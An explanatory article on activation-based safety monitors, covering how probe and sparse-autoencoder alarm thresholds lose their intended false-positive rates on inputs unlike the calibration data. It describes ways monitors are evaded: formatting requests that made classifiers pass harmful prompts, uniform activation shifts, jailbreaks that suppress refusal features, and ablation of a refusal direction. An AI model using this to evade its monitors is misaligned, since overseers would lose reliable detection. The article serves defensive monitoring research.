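# Do activation thresholds in interpretability-based monitors hold on inputs unlike their calibration data?

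## What an activation threshold is and what fixes it

An activation monitor is a safety system that reduces numbers from inside a language model to a single score while the model processes a prompt or writes an answer. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a fixed value, called the threshold. Depending on the system, an alarm may block the answer, send the exchange to a slower classifier that uses more compute, or bring in a human reviewer.

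Large developers now use such monitors. Google runs them in Gemini against cyber misuse, drawing on work that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in which an activation monitor screens every exchange. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. These monitors are attractive because they reuse activations the model already computes and so add little arithmetic. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues put that arithmetic at about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small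 separate classifier.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, often thousands of numbers long. This vector is the token's activation, or hidden state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that enter the model and the words that leave it.

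A linear probe is a small classifier on top of an activation. It has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant, and its score for an activation h is

s = w · h + b

Developers train the probe on labelled examples, adjusting w and b until harmful text scores high and benign text scores low. Many probes first standardize the activation by subtracting a stored mean from each number and dividing the result by a stored standard deviation. In Shire and Kim (2026), *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, for example, both statistics come from the prompts used to train the probe. They then stay fixed in the monitor, even when the inputs change.

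A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different starting point. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token, partly because the SAE has its own firing cut-off and sets weaker strengths to zero. People can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production-scale model.

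A monitor can use one feature directly or a probe trained on many. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues present as preliminary work, describes classifiers trained on features to detect prompts about bioweapons. One of the simplest was a small decision tree over three features: one active on mentions of dangerous pathogens, one on ways to aerosolize something and one on ways to keep a pathogen viable. The tree's cut-offs were all close to zero, so it effectively tested only whether each feature was active.

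Probes and features score every token, but an alarm usually concerns a whole prompt or conversation, so some rule has to combine the token scores into one. For example, a 1,000-token prompt might contain 980 harmless tokens that score −1 and a 20-token passage about a weapon whose tokens each score 5. The mean is −0.88, barely above the −1 of a wholly harmless prompt. The maximum is 5, but one stray token scoring 5 in a harmless prompt would produce the same maximum. An exponential moving average is a compromise. At each token, the running value becomes the average of the new score and the previous running value, and the monitor keeps the highest value reached. The stray token raises that value only to 2, while the 20-token passage raises it almost to 5.

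The choice of pooling rule has large effects. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe on the mean activation did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. With a moving average, the same kind of probe outperformed a classifier that uses about 2% as much compute as the main model. Bricken and colleagues compared a feature's maximum over the prompt with its strength at the last token. The maximum did better on every synthetic dataset but worse on the one they label "human", and they could not determine why. A threshold such as 2.0 therefore has meaning only for a particular probe and pooling rule.

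### The alarm rule and its error rates

Once each input has a single score, the rule is short: raise an alarm if s > τ, where τ is the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write out the usual way of choosing τ. The operator collects benign prompts, the calibration data, scores them all, and takes the value that only a chosen share of them exceeds, typically 1% or 5%. (This quantile rule has a sampling error of its own.)

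At a fixed threshold, a monitor has a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful cases that do. Together, these two rates are the monitor's operating point. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a 78% TPR at a 1% FPR. Its method has Claude assess its own conversations, with a stronger classifier's verdicts as ground truth, but an activation monitor's operating point is reported in the same way. Both rates also need a unit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that operators bear the burden of false alarms per task or per agent run, while researchers often count them per dataset row.

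On benign data like the calibration data, the way the threshold is set produces the intended false positive rate (FPR) whatever the probe's quality, and a better probe raises the true positive rate. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) randomly split 250 safe prompts in half 100 times, each time setting a threshold for a 5% FPR on one half and measuring the FPR on the other. The measured FPR was near 5% for every scoring method, including poor ones, because the halves came from the same pool, so a prompt in one was as likely to score high as a prompt in the other. The methods differed in how many unsafe prompts they caught at that threshold. The best caught 86.0%, a logistic probe 50.7%, and the weakest 6.2%. However good the probe is, the procedure doesn't guarantee the intended FPR on benign data of another kind.

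Most papers summarize a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With S⁺ the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ the score of a random benign one, Gao gives it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) depends on the highest-scoring 1% of benign cases, but AUROC gives those cases no more weight than any other 1%.

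A detector with a high AUROC can therefore be nearly useless at a particular threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK on Llama-2 against one family of jailbreaks, prompts that use an added suffix to get past a model's safety training. Its AUROC was 0.942, but at a threshold set for a 5% FPR it caught only 11.4% of the attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the realized FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increased that share to 100%, because the missed attacks' scores were clustered just below the original threshold. Average accuracy can also hide poor detection at a low FPR. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting text classifiers reason before answering improved their overall accuracy, but at a 1% FPR it cut the share of harmful cases that one safety classifier caught from 40.0% to 13.8%. According to the same paper, deployed classifiers often need an FPR below 1%.

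### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In much of machine learning, "calibrated" describes probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it assigns 0.9, nine in ten are harmful. A threshold is calibrated if it produces the FPR it was set for, so a threshold set for a 1% FPR raises an alarm on 1% of benign inputs. Shire and Kim explicitly distinguish these two senses. Threshold transfer is the question of whether a threshold fitted on one distribution keeps its intended FPR on another. It concerns only the threshold sense, which is how "calibrated" is used below.

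A threshold can have a known false positive rate (FPR) even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Cubing every score and the threshold leaves the same inputs raising alarms, so the FPR is unchanged, but the scores no longer match observed frequencies. Conversely, a threshold that looks like a probability does not determine the FPR. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), for example, measured an FPR of 3.7% for an activation-based classifier at a threshold of 0.9.

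Probabilities also depend on how common harm is. Suppose a score of 0.9 is the correct probability of harm when half the inputs are harmful, so the odds are nine to one. If only one input in a thousand is harmful and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of nine to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The FPR stays the same because it depends only on benign scores.

### A worked example

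Suppose the benign scores in the calibration data follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure every score in standard deviations above their mean. One percent of a Gaussian lies above 2.33, so the operator sets the threshold there. Later the monitor meets benign inputs whose scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ on the same scale. With Φ for the share of a standard Gaussian below a given value, the realized rate is

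FPR = 1 − Φ((2.33 − μ) / σ)

| Benign scores in use | From mean to threshold, in new standard deviations | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the calibration data | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.4% |
| Spread wider by a fifth | 1.94 | 2.6% |
| Both changes | 1.52 | 6.4% |

A shift of half a standard deviation would be hard to notice on a plot of the two sets of scores, but it more than triples the false alarms. The two changes together also add more false alarms than the sum of their separate effects, because a Gaussian's density rises quickly toward its centre, so each further step pushes a larger share of benign inputs over the threshold. Shire and Kim use the same formula to estimate how far the FPR has moved after a model update, based on the mean and standard deviation of stored benign prompts' scores. Real scores are not exactly Gaussian, and the departures matter most in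 the tail, where a 1% threshold sits, so the table shows roughly how sensitive the FPR is but can't replace counting false alarms.

If we add harmful inputs whose scores have the same spread but are centred on 3, the threshold of 2.33 gives a TPR of 75%, and AUROC is 0.98. Raising every score, harmful and benign, by 0.5 increases the FPR to 3.4% and the TPR to 88%. Lowering every score by 0.5 instead reduces the FPR to 0.2% and the TPR to 57%, so the monitor raises fewer alarms but misses many more harmful inputs. AUROC is the same in all three cases because it depends only on how harmful scores rank against benign ones, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change that ranking.

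A linear probe's scores can easily all shift by the same amount. If a change adds the same vector v to every activation, the probe's score changes by w · v on every input. Shire and Kim used such a vector as a simulated attack on their monitors, and AUROC did not change.

AUROC changes little even when only the benign scores move. If they rise by 0.5 and the harmful scores stay the same, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.96 while the FPR rises from 1% to 3.4%. Shire and Kim found a more extreme discrepancy with publicly released models. In their worst case, an update raised a frozen threshold's FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons.

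### Why a few points of false alarms matter

An FPR of 3.4% where the operator intended 1% can look like a small miss. Whether it is small depends on how rare harmful inputs are. If a share π of inputs is harmful, the share of alarms that are genuine is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If a monitor screens a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and catches 78% of the harmful ones, it raises 780 genuine alarms. At a 1% FPR, it also raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 benign requests, so about 7% of all alarms are genuine. At 3.4%, there are about 34,000 false alarms, and 2.2% of all alarms are genuine. At 6.4%, there are nearly 64,000 false alarms, and 1.2% of all alarms are genuine. Reviewers then have six times as many alarms to check as at 1%, but the number of harmful requests among them is still 780.

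The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, and a different value would change the shares a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of pooling, also assume without measuring it that harmful inputs are a negligible part of production traffic. *Baszta* (2026) shows the effect at a higher base rate. It quotes an evaluation of three text classifiers on real user traffic in a Polish chatbot setting, where it puts the harmful share at a few percent. The three classifiers were correct in 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% of the alarms they raised.

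How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. In the Constitutional Classifiers++ system, the probe passed about 5.5% of production traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. Refusing 5.5% of all requests would have made the product unusable, but checking them a second time is practical. If the probe's threshold drifts toward more alarms, the system mainly uses more computing power, but if it drifts toward fewer, the harmful exchanges the probe misses never reach the stronger classifier.

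### How inputs in use can differ from the calibration data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to fit a monitor and the data it processes in use. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a monitor calibrated on short English instructions may later process source code, long contracts or Korean text. Even if these inputs are benign, their scores can differ from those of the calibration data, which changes the FPR. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a threshold set for a 5% FPR on one collection of benign prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set for over-cautious classifiers.

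A threshold can also flag a smaller share of inputs in deployment than in calibration. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems, built from text classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On Anthropic's production traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

In label shift, only the ratio of harmful to benign inputs changes, and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. FPR and TPR therefore don't change, but the share of alarms that are genuine does, as in the calculation above. Pure label shift is probably uncommon, since a rise in misuse tends to bring new styles of attack.

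When the developer fine-tunes the monitored model or replaces it with a new version, the activations change even for the same prompts, but the monitor still uses its old weights, stored means and threshold.

All three kinds of change act on quantities fitted on particular data, and even a simple monitor has several of these. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents one such monitor, a probe built with 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, split into training, validation and test sets. The unmodified training prompts determine the probe's weights and the scale by which it divides each feature. The unmodified validation prompts determine the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights small, and the benign ones among them determine the threshold, which is set for an FPR of at most 5%. The probe also depends on the SAE and the language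 model beneath it, each trained on its own text. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifiers did better when the data for the model, the SAE and the classifier all used, or all omitted, the tags that mark human and assistant turns.

More calibration data of the same kind reduces the threshold's sampling error, as Gao notes, but it cannot guarantee that the calibration data match the deployment inputs. Anyone relying on a threshold therefore needs to know which of these quantities, from the SAE's dictionary to τ, the developers fitted on data unlike the inputs the monitor will receive.

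## How training text sets the scale and cut-offs of sparse-autoencoder features

The threshold of a monitor built on SAE features depends on numbers fitted when the SAE was trained, which the operator usually did not choose. Training an SAE is expensive, so most outside researchers download a finished one, for example from the open collection *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Its main release has more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text similar to the first Gemma models' pretraining data, which was mostly English. Nearly all of them use activations from the base models, before any tuning for chat.

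### From activation to feature strength

For one feature and one token, the encoder of a Gemma Scope SAE computes

x = h / r

p = e · (x − c) + b

f = p if p > θ, otherwise 0

The first line divides the activation h by a scale r to give x, with r chosen so that the squared length of x averages 1 over the training text. Activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and this scaling lets the same training settings work for all of them. The second line subtracts c, the constant vector in the SAE's reconstruction, measures how far the result points along the feature's encoder direction e, and adds a bias b to give the pre-activation p. The third line sets the feature's strength to zero if p is at or below the firing cut-off θ, and to p if it is above. This rule is called JumpReLU because the strength jumps from zero to θ instead of rising smoothly.

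All five fitted quantities (r, c, e, b and θ) come from the training text. The scale is an average over its tokens, excluding the special tokens that start, end or pad a document. Training adjusts the other four to reconstruct the activations on that text using few active features.

Someone who downloads the SAE won't find r among its parameters. After training, Lieberum and colleagues multiply the scale into the rest, so that the encoder accepts raw activations:

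p′ = e · h + b′, where b′ = r(b − e · c) and θ′ = rθ

No normalization step remains to inspect, but every bias and cut-off still depends on how long activations were, on average, on pretraining text.

Older SAEs use a plain ReLU, which has a cut-off of zero, so only the bias can keep a feature from firing. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains the drawback with a toy model in which the pre-activation is high when a concept is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. Lowering the bias removes the false activations but also makes every true one too weak, whereas a separate cut-off removes the false activations without changing the true ones. This cut-off works roughly like a monitor's alarm threshold for a single feature, and its position suits tokens with and without the concept as they occur in the training text.

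### How training chooses the cut-offs

A JumpReLU SAE has a separate cut-off for each feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that if one cut-off θ rises slightly, the expected loss changes at the rate

(E[I | p = θ] − λ) · q(θ), with I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here d is the feature's direction in the reconstruction x̂, and I measures how much worse the reconstruction would be if the feature were inactive. The average covers only tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the cut-off, and q(θ) is the density of such tokens. Training moves the cut-off toward the point where the bracket is zero, which is where the feature's average benefit on these tokens equals the penalty for using it.

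Both the average and the density are properties of the training text and are unrelated to harm or false alarms. In practice, the cut-off is moved only by tokens whose pre-activations fall inside a window 0.001 wide around it, with activation vectors scaled to a mean squared length of 1. If a concept is rare in web text, few tokens fall in that window, and this could easily be true of a feature for making pathogens airborne.

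Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, use a single cut-off for the whole dictionary. During training, their method takes a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest activations in the batch. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, that is 131,072 activations, which the tokens may share out unevenly. A monitor can't work this way, because whether a feature fired on one user's request would depend on which other requests happened to be in the batch. After training, the developers therefore replace the selection with a fixed cut-off:

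θ = average over batches of the smallest positive activation kept

On text like that in the batches, this leaves about k features active per token on average, but the average can differ from k on other text. Bussmann and colleagues trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens, so their SAEs were not trained on any token with as much preceding text as one deep inside a long contract. Even in their evaluation, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80.

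Estimates of a cut-off can be quite precise. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports cut-offs for SAEs trained with three random seeds on each of two models. The cut-offs ranged from 0.783 to 0.787 for the standard model and from 0.741 to 0.743 for the adversarially trained one. The gap between the models is about ten times the spread between seeds. But a precise cut-off for one model and one kind of text may still be wrong for a different model or kind of text.

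A third option is to set each feature's cut-off by its firing rate. *MetaSAEs* (2026) does this for a BatchTopK SAE, choosing each cut-off so that the feature fires as often on 5 million tokens as it did under batch selection. This resembles the quantile rule for alarm thresholds and has the same weaknesses. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 50 times in such a sample, so its measured rate has a sampling error of about 14%. The firing rates also match only on text similar to the sample.

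TopK SAEs keep the k strongest features on every token instead of using a stored cut-off. This fixes the number of active features, but whether a feature is active now depends on how strong the others are. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that each newly active feature forces another one off. Unusual wording around a dangerous request could therefore turn off the feature that detects the danger, even if that feature's own pre-activation doesn't change.

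### One scale for all text, or one for each token

The scale r is a stored statistic of the training data, like the means and variances that a batch-normalization layer keeps. The alternative is to normalize each token's activation by its own length. Gemma 2 does this with RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries before each attention and MLP block. Lieberum and colleagues also trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The transcoders take their input just after RMSNorm, where every activation has the same length. But the SAEs for the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, take activations whose lengths vary.

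Suppose a feature has a bias of −2 and a cut-off of 1, with the scale already folded in. On some token, the activation's projection onto the encoder direction is 2.5, so the pre-activation is 0.5, which is below the cut-off, and the feature does not fire. If the activation were 30% longer in the same direction, the projection would be 3.25 and the feature would fire with a strength of 1.25. Any increase in length above 20% would make it fire. The bias magnifies the effect because it does not grow with the activation, so a 30% increase in length multiplies the pre-activation by 2.5. With per-token normalization, the two activations would give identical results.

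The effect on the firing rate can be even larger. Suppose the projection is Gaussian across ordinary benign tokens, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, and the feature fires when the projection exceeds 3.

| Length of activations | Share of tokens on which the feature fires |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 0.03% |
| As in the training text | 0.6% |
| 10% longer | 1.5% |
| 30% longer | 5.1% |

For some monitors, this is also the alarm rate per token. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree that effectively tested only whether features were active, so the SAE's firing cut-off served as the threshold.

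Dividing by the new average length would fully repair the damage only if every activation had grown by the same factor, but lengths vary even within a single prompt. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for a chat model, they left out the tokens that open the user's turn because these have a much larger norm than the rest. One scale can't suit both those tokens and the user's words, and a monitor that takes a feature's maximum over the whole prompt may take that maximum from the chat template.

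Per-token normalization has drawbacks too. It discards any information carried by the length of the activation vectors, and it doesn't correct for changes in their direction, which happen when the subject, language or format of the text changes.

### Feature drift on chat text

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured how well SAEs trained on web text work on chat. They trained SAEs at three depths for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, each with a chat-tuned counterpart, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining corpus. They then tested the SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses.

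Switching from web text to chat text raised unexplained variance by about 5%, roughly twice the further 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model. SAEs trained directly on chat models and chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with hardly any loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training text. That explanation fits the idea that unfamiliar text causes most of the loss in the other models.

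They also compared which features were active in a base model and its chat version on the same SlimPajama text. They used only tokens where the two models' activations pointed in clearly different directions (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio was 0.1 to 0.5. Since their SAEs keep 100 features per token, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

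This is strong evidence that chat tuning changes which features fire, but both models were given the same text, so the overlap figure measures the effect of changing the model, not the input. The researchers chose tokens where the models disagreed, and the overlap was presumably higher on the other 83% to 87%. They also used TopK SAEs, so the result does not test a stored cut-off.

Their case study on refusal is more relevant to safety monitors. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked features by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared on both lists. They then used each list to approximate the "refusal direction", the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction stops the model from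 refusing. Removing the version built from the chat list cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the version built from the base list left it at about 70%. A developer who picked features using the base model's activations would have chosen mostly the wrong ones for the chat model.

An SAE's training text affects which features it learns. Galichin and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which SAEs trained on a base model could approximate the refusal direction when their training text came from chats. One likely reason is that web pages often mention weapons and crime but seldom contain a harmful request addressed to an assistant, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little from using one for such requests.

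Training on instructions does not guarantee a better dictionary, though. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed and measured the share of features the two had in common. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model, the share was 29% when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated and 13% when they were trained on FLAN, an instruction dataset. Pythia has had no instruction tuning, so FLAN was unlike its training data. The match between the SAE's training text and the model's training data seems to matter, as well as the match with the monitor's inputs.

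### Why good reconstruction does not settle the firing rate

Developers who reuse an SAE on new text often check only its reconstruction error, which reveals little about any one feature. Suppose activations have a mean squared length of 1 and a feature wrongly fires with strength 0.1. If this mistake is unrelated to the rest of the error, it adds 0.01 to the squared error on that token. If the feature's firing rate then rises tenfold, from one token in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the average error increases by about 0.000009, less than a thousandth of one percent of the mean squared length. The 5% loss on chat text in *Feature Drift* is thousands of times larger, so a developer looking at the total error would miss the tenfold rise, even though a monitor using that feature would raise far more alarms.

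Lieberum and colleagues' results show the same insensitivity in real SAEs. They applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version's activations, both unchanged and rescaled to the average length of the pretraining activations. Fewer features were active after rescaling, which suggests that the chat activations had been longer. Yet the trade-off between the number of active features and reconstruction quality got only very slightly worse. In both cases, reconstruction was about as good as expected for the number of active features, so we cannot tell from reconstruction quality which firing rates were right.

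Another common check is to insert the SAE's reconstruction into the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. On text written by the chat model, the base SAEs did almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations. On users' prompts, inserting a base SAE sometimes even improved the predictions. Lieberum and colleagues explain that chat tuning does not train a model to predict what users write, so its predictions on prompts are not especially good even without an SAE. Prediction loss is therefore a poor test of an SAE for a monitor that screens prompts.

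These checks can still reveal large mismatches. Across subsets of the Pile, a mixed text collection, the Gemma Scope SAEs did worst on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Bad results are a good reason to distrust the features, but even good results don't establish how often the features fire.

There are also doubts about what the features represent, even on familiar data. In a synthetic test with known true features, SAEs recovered only 9% of them (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trace one source of error to the number of features that may be active per token. If it is too low or too high, the SAE mixes several concepts into one feature. They look for the right number separately for each training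 distribution and conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features. A feature that mixes "pathogen" with something that usually accompanies it in web text may look clean there, but fire on other text when only the accompanying concept is present.

### SAE features as classifiers on unfamiliar text

In early work on bioweapons classifiers, Bricken and colleagues found that, besides the need for matching chat tags, adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved results on all but one of their test sets. They then translated a test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and put parts of it into encodings such as base64. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this altered set, against 0.90 for a probe on the raw activations, a wider gap than on the untranslated set. The classifier therefore still usually ranked harmful prompts above benign ones after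 a large change of format. But a threshold set on the English prompts might have produced a very different false-positive rate on the altered set, because the scores of harmful and benign prompts could have shifted in the same direction.

The same classifiers relied on a spurious cue, treating instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, as evidence of harmlessness. The feature that fires on these instructions had a large negative weight. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in several synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. Bricken and colleagues wrote three formatting requests that activate the feature and attached each of them to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier and the raw-activation probe both scored almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Since both made this error, the fault lay in the labelled data, and the SAE made it visible.

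A cue like this can also raise the false-positive rate without any attacker. If many benign calibration prompts contain formatting requests, their scores are low. When real users ask the same questions without those requests, their prompts score higher and more of them cross the threshold.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched a Gemma 2 chat model for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They selected the best features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and fitted a scale and a constant for each. On further SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe on the raw activations about 90%. They then tested both on four other datasets: a second set of passage questions, yes/no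 questions, equations with or without an unknown variable, and questions about celebrities or invented people.

The results ranged from almost random to better than the linear probe. Several features did well on the equations, but the top features did badly on the yes/no questions, and the linear probe did badly on celebrities. Searching each dataset separately always found a feature that was more than 80% accurate, but it was often not one that the SQuAD search had picked. Rewording the prompt template in five ways made little difference, so a change of subject and task was harder to handle than a change of phrasing.

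Heindrich and colleagues searched for relevant features both before and after JumpReLU, which applies the firing cut-off. They found fewer after it because many features were inactive, although some of the remaining ones still generalized well. A monitor can also use pre-activations, which avoids the stored cut-offs and keeps the information from tokens just below them. The bias and scale remain, so longer activation vectors still raise the monitor's scores.

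Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a negative result for SAEs in detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike the training data. This does not flatly contradict the advantage SAEs showed on translated text, where the prompts kept their meaning and the SAE had been trained on extra biology data. But an operator has little basis for assuming that SAE features will transfer to unfamiliar inputs better than a probe on raw activations.

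### What direct counts of active features show

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly measuring how SAE features fire on unfamiliar text. They trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs only on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories without spelling mistakes. As they put one typo into each of a growing share of the words, the number of different features active in a story rose almost linearly, and it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The count also rose when they added typos to exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, and they report extra active features on successful jailbreaks.

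The study used plain ReLU SAEs because TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active features during training. The SAE for Llama was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The study therefore shows that unfamiliar input can activate additional features, but not how much a JumpReLU or BatchTopK cut-off fitted on web text would suppress or amplify the effect.

Suresh and colleagues also use the firing rates to build a warning signal. Their "energy score" is the reconstruction error plus the sum of the active features' strengths, each weighted by log((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of training examples on which the feature fired. Features that were rare in training therefore count for more. Typos in half the words raised the mean score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so mild shifts would be hard to detect from a single input.

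Changes in feature strength are also fairly systematic. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* applied punctuation edits, irrelevant context and format wrappers to 1,000 English prompts. Stronger edits produced stronger responses in the most affected features, with a median rank correlation of 0.95 for punctuation, 0.74 for irrelevant context and 0.50 for wrappers. On new variants of the edits, features chosen for their response moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets of the same size. A monitor's errors may therefore not average out, because if all the inputs from one application use the same wrapper, it may shift a feature in the same direction on all of them.

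Features can also stop activating when the context changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* examines features that are active for a noun but inactive when compatible adjectives come before it. It separates features whose pre-activation ends up near zero from those whose pre-activation becomes strongly negative. Lowering the cut-off could restore the first kind but not the second. Using SAEs trained on base models, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that jailbreaks suppress refusal-related features in the corresponding chat models.

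Cho and colleagues fed SAEs random tokens as an extreme case. They call a feature "fake" if it fires on more than 10% of this input. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on text the language model generated had a smaller share of fake features than SAEs trained on web text. But these were TopK SAEs, which activate a fixed number of features even on nonsense, so the test can show which features respond but not whether the number of active features rises.

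No published study appears to compare the firing rates of JumpReLU or BatchTopK features on web text, where their cut-offs were fitted, with their rates on jailbreaks or agent transcripts. The measurement would not be difficult. Lieberum and colleagues computed each feature's firing frequency over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. An operator could run the same count on benign inputs from the monitor's own traffic and compare the two rates for the few features the monitor uses. In 20 million tokens, a feature that fires once per 100,000 tokens would fire about 200 times, enough to measure its rate to within about 7%. If a feature fired ten times as often on benign agent runs as on web pages, the operator would know to calibrate the alarm threshold on agent runs.

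## Choosing calibration data and setting the threshold

An operator who downloads an SAE gets its firing cut-offs but still has to choose the alarm threshold. Computing the threshold as a quantile of benign scores takes one line of code, but the operator first has to choose the benign examples, put them in the format of live traffic, keep them separate from the probe's training data, and decide what share of them may raise an alarm. These steps require judgement, and the choice of examples probably matters most.

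### Which benign examples to use

Web text is the most plentiful option, with millions of documents available, enough to estimate an FPR far below 0.1%. But a web page has no chat template, user request or assistant reply, so a probe that reads the model's answers has nothing comparable to score. Web text also includes unlabelled instructions for crime and violence. It suits monitors that screen raw documents, such as pages an agent downloads, better than those that screen conversations. None of the four published monitors described below used it to set an alarm threshold.

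Curated instruction sets such as Dolly and Alpaca consist of short tasks with answers. They are public and almost entirely benign, so researchers can reproduce one another's thresholds. But their prompts are tidier than what people type into a chatbot, and thresholds set on them tend to produce too many false alarms on real users' prompts. One cause may be that the same collections also supply the monitor's training data. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 Dolly prompts to set the threshold for a linear probe. The probe's 800 benign training examples included 300 other Dolly prompts. They had removed duplicates, yet Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts, which pulled the threshold down.

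A calibration set makes a monitor look better than it is if it leaves out harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because these are the benign cases most likely to raise an alarm. Some datasets, such as OR-Bench, collect such prompts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency".

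Deciding how many difficult prompts to include is hard, though. Suppose that at some threshold 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 30% of difficult ones raise an alarm. If difficult prompts are 1% of traffic, the overall FPR is about 0.8%. If they are half of the calibration set, the FPR measured there is about 15%. An operator who required a 1% FPR on that set would raise the threshold far above what the traffic requires and miss harmful inputs as a result. Tehabsim and colleagues keep OR-Bench out of the threshold calculation and use it only as a separate control. This seems safer unless the operator knows the true share of difficult prompts and can weight the examples to match.

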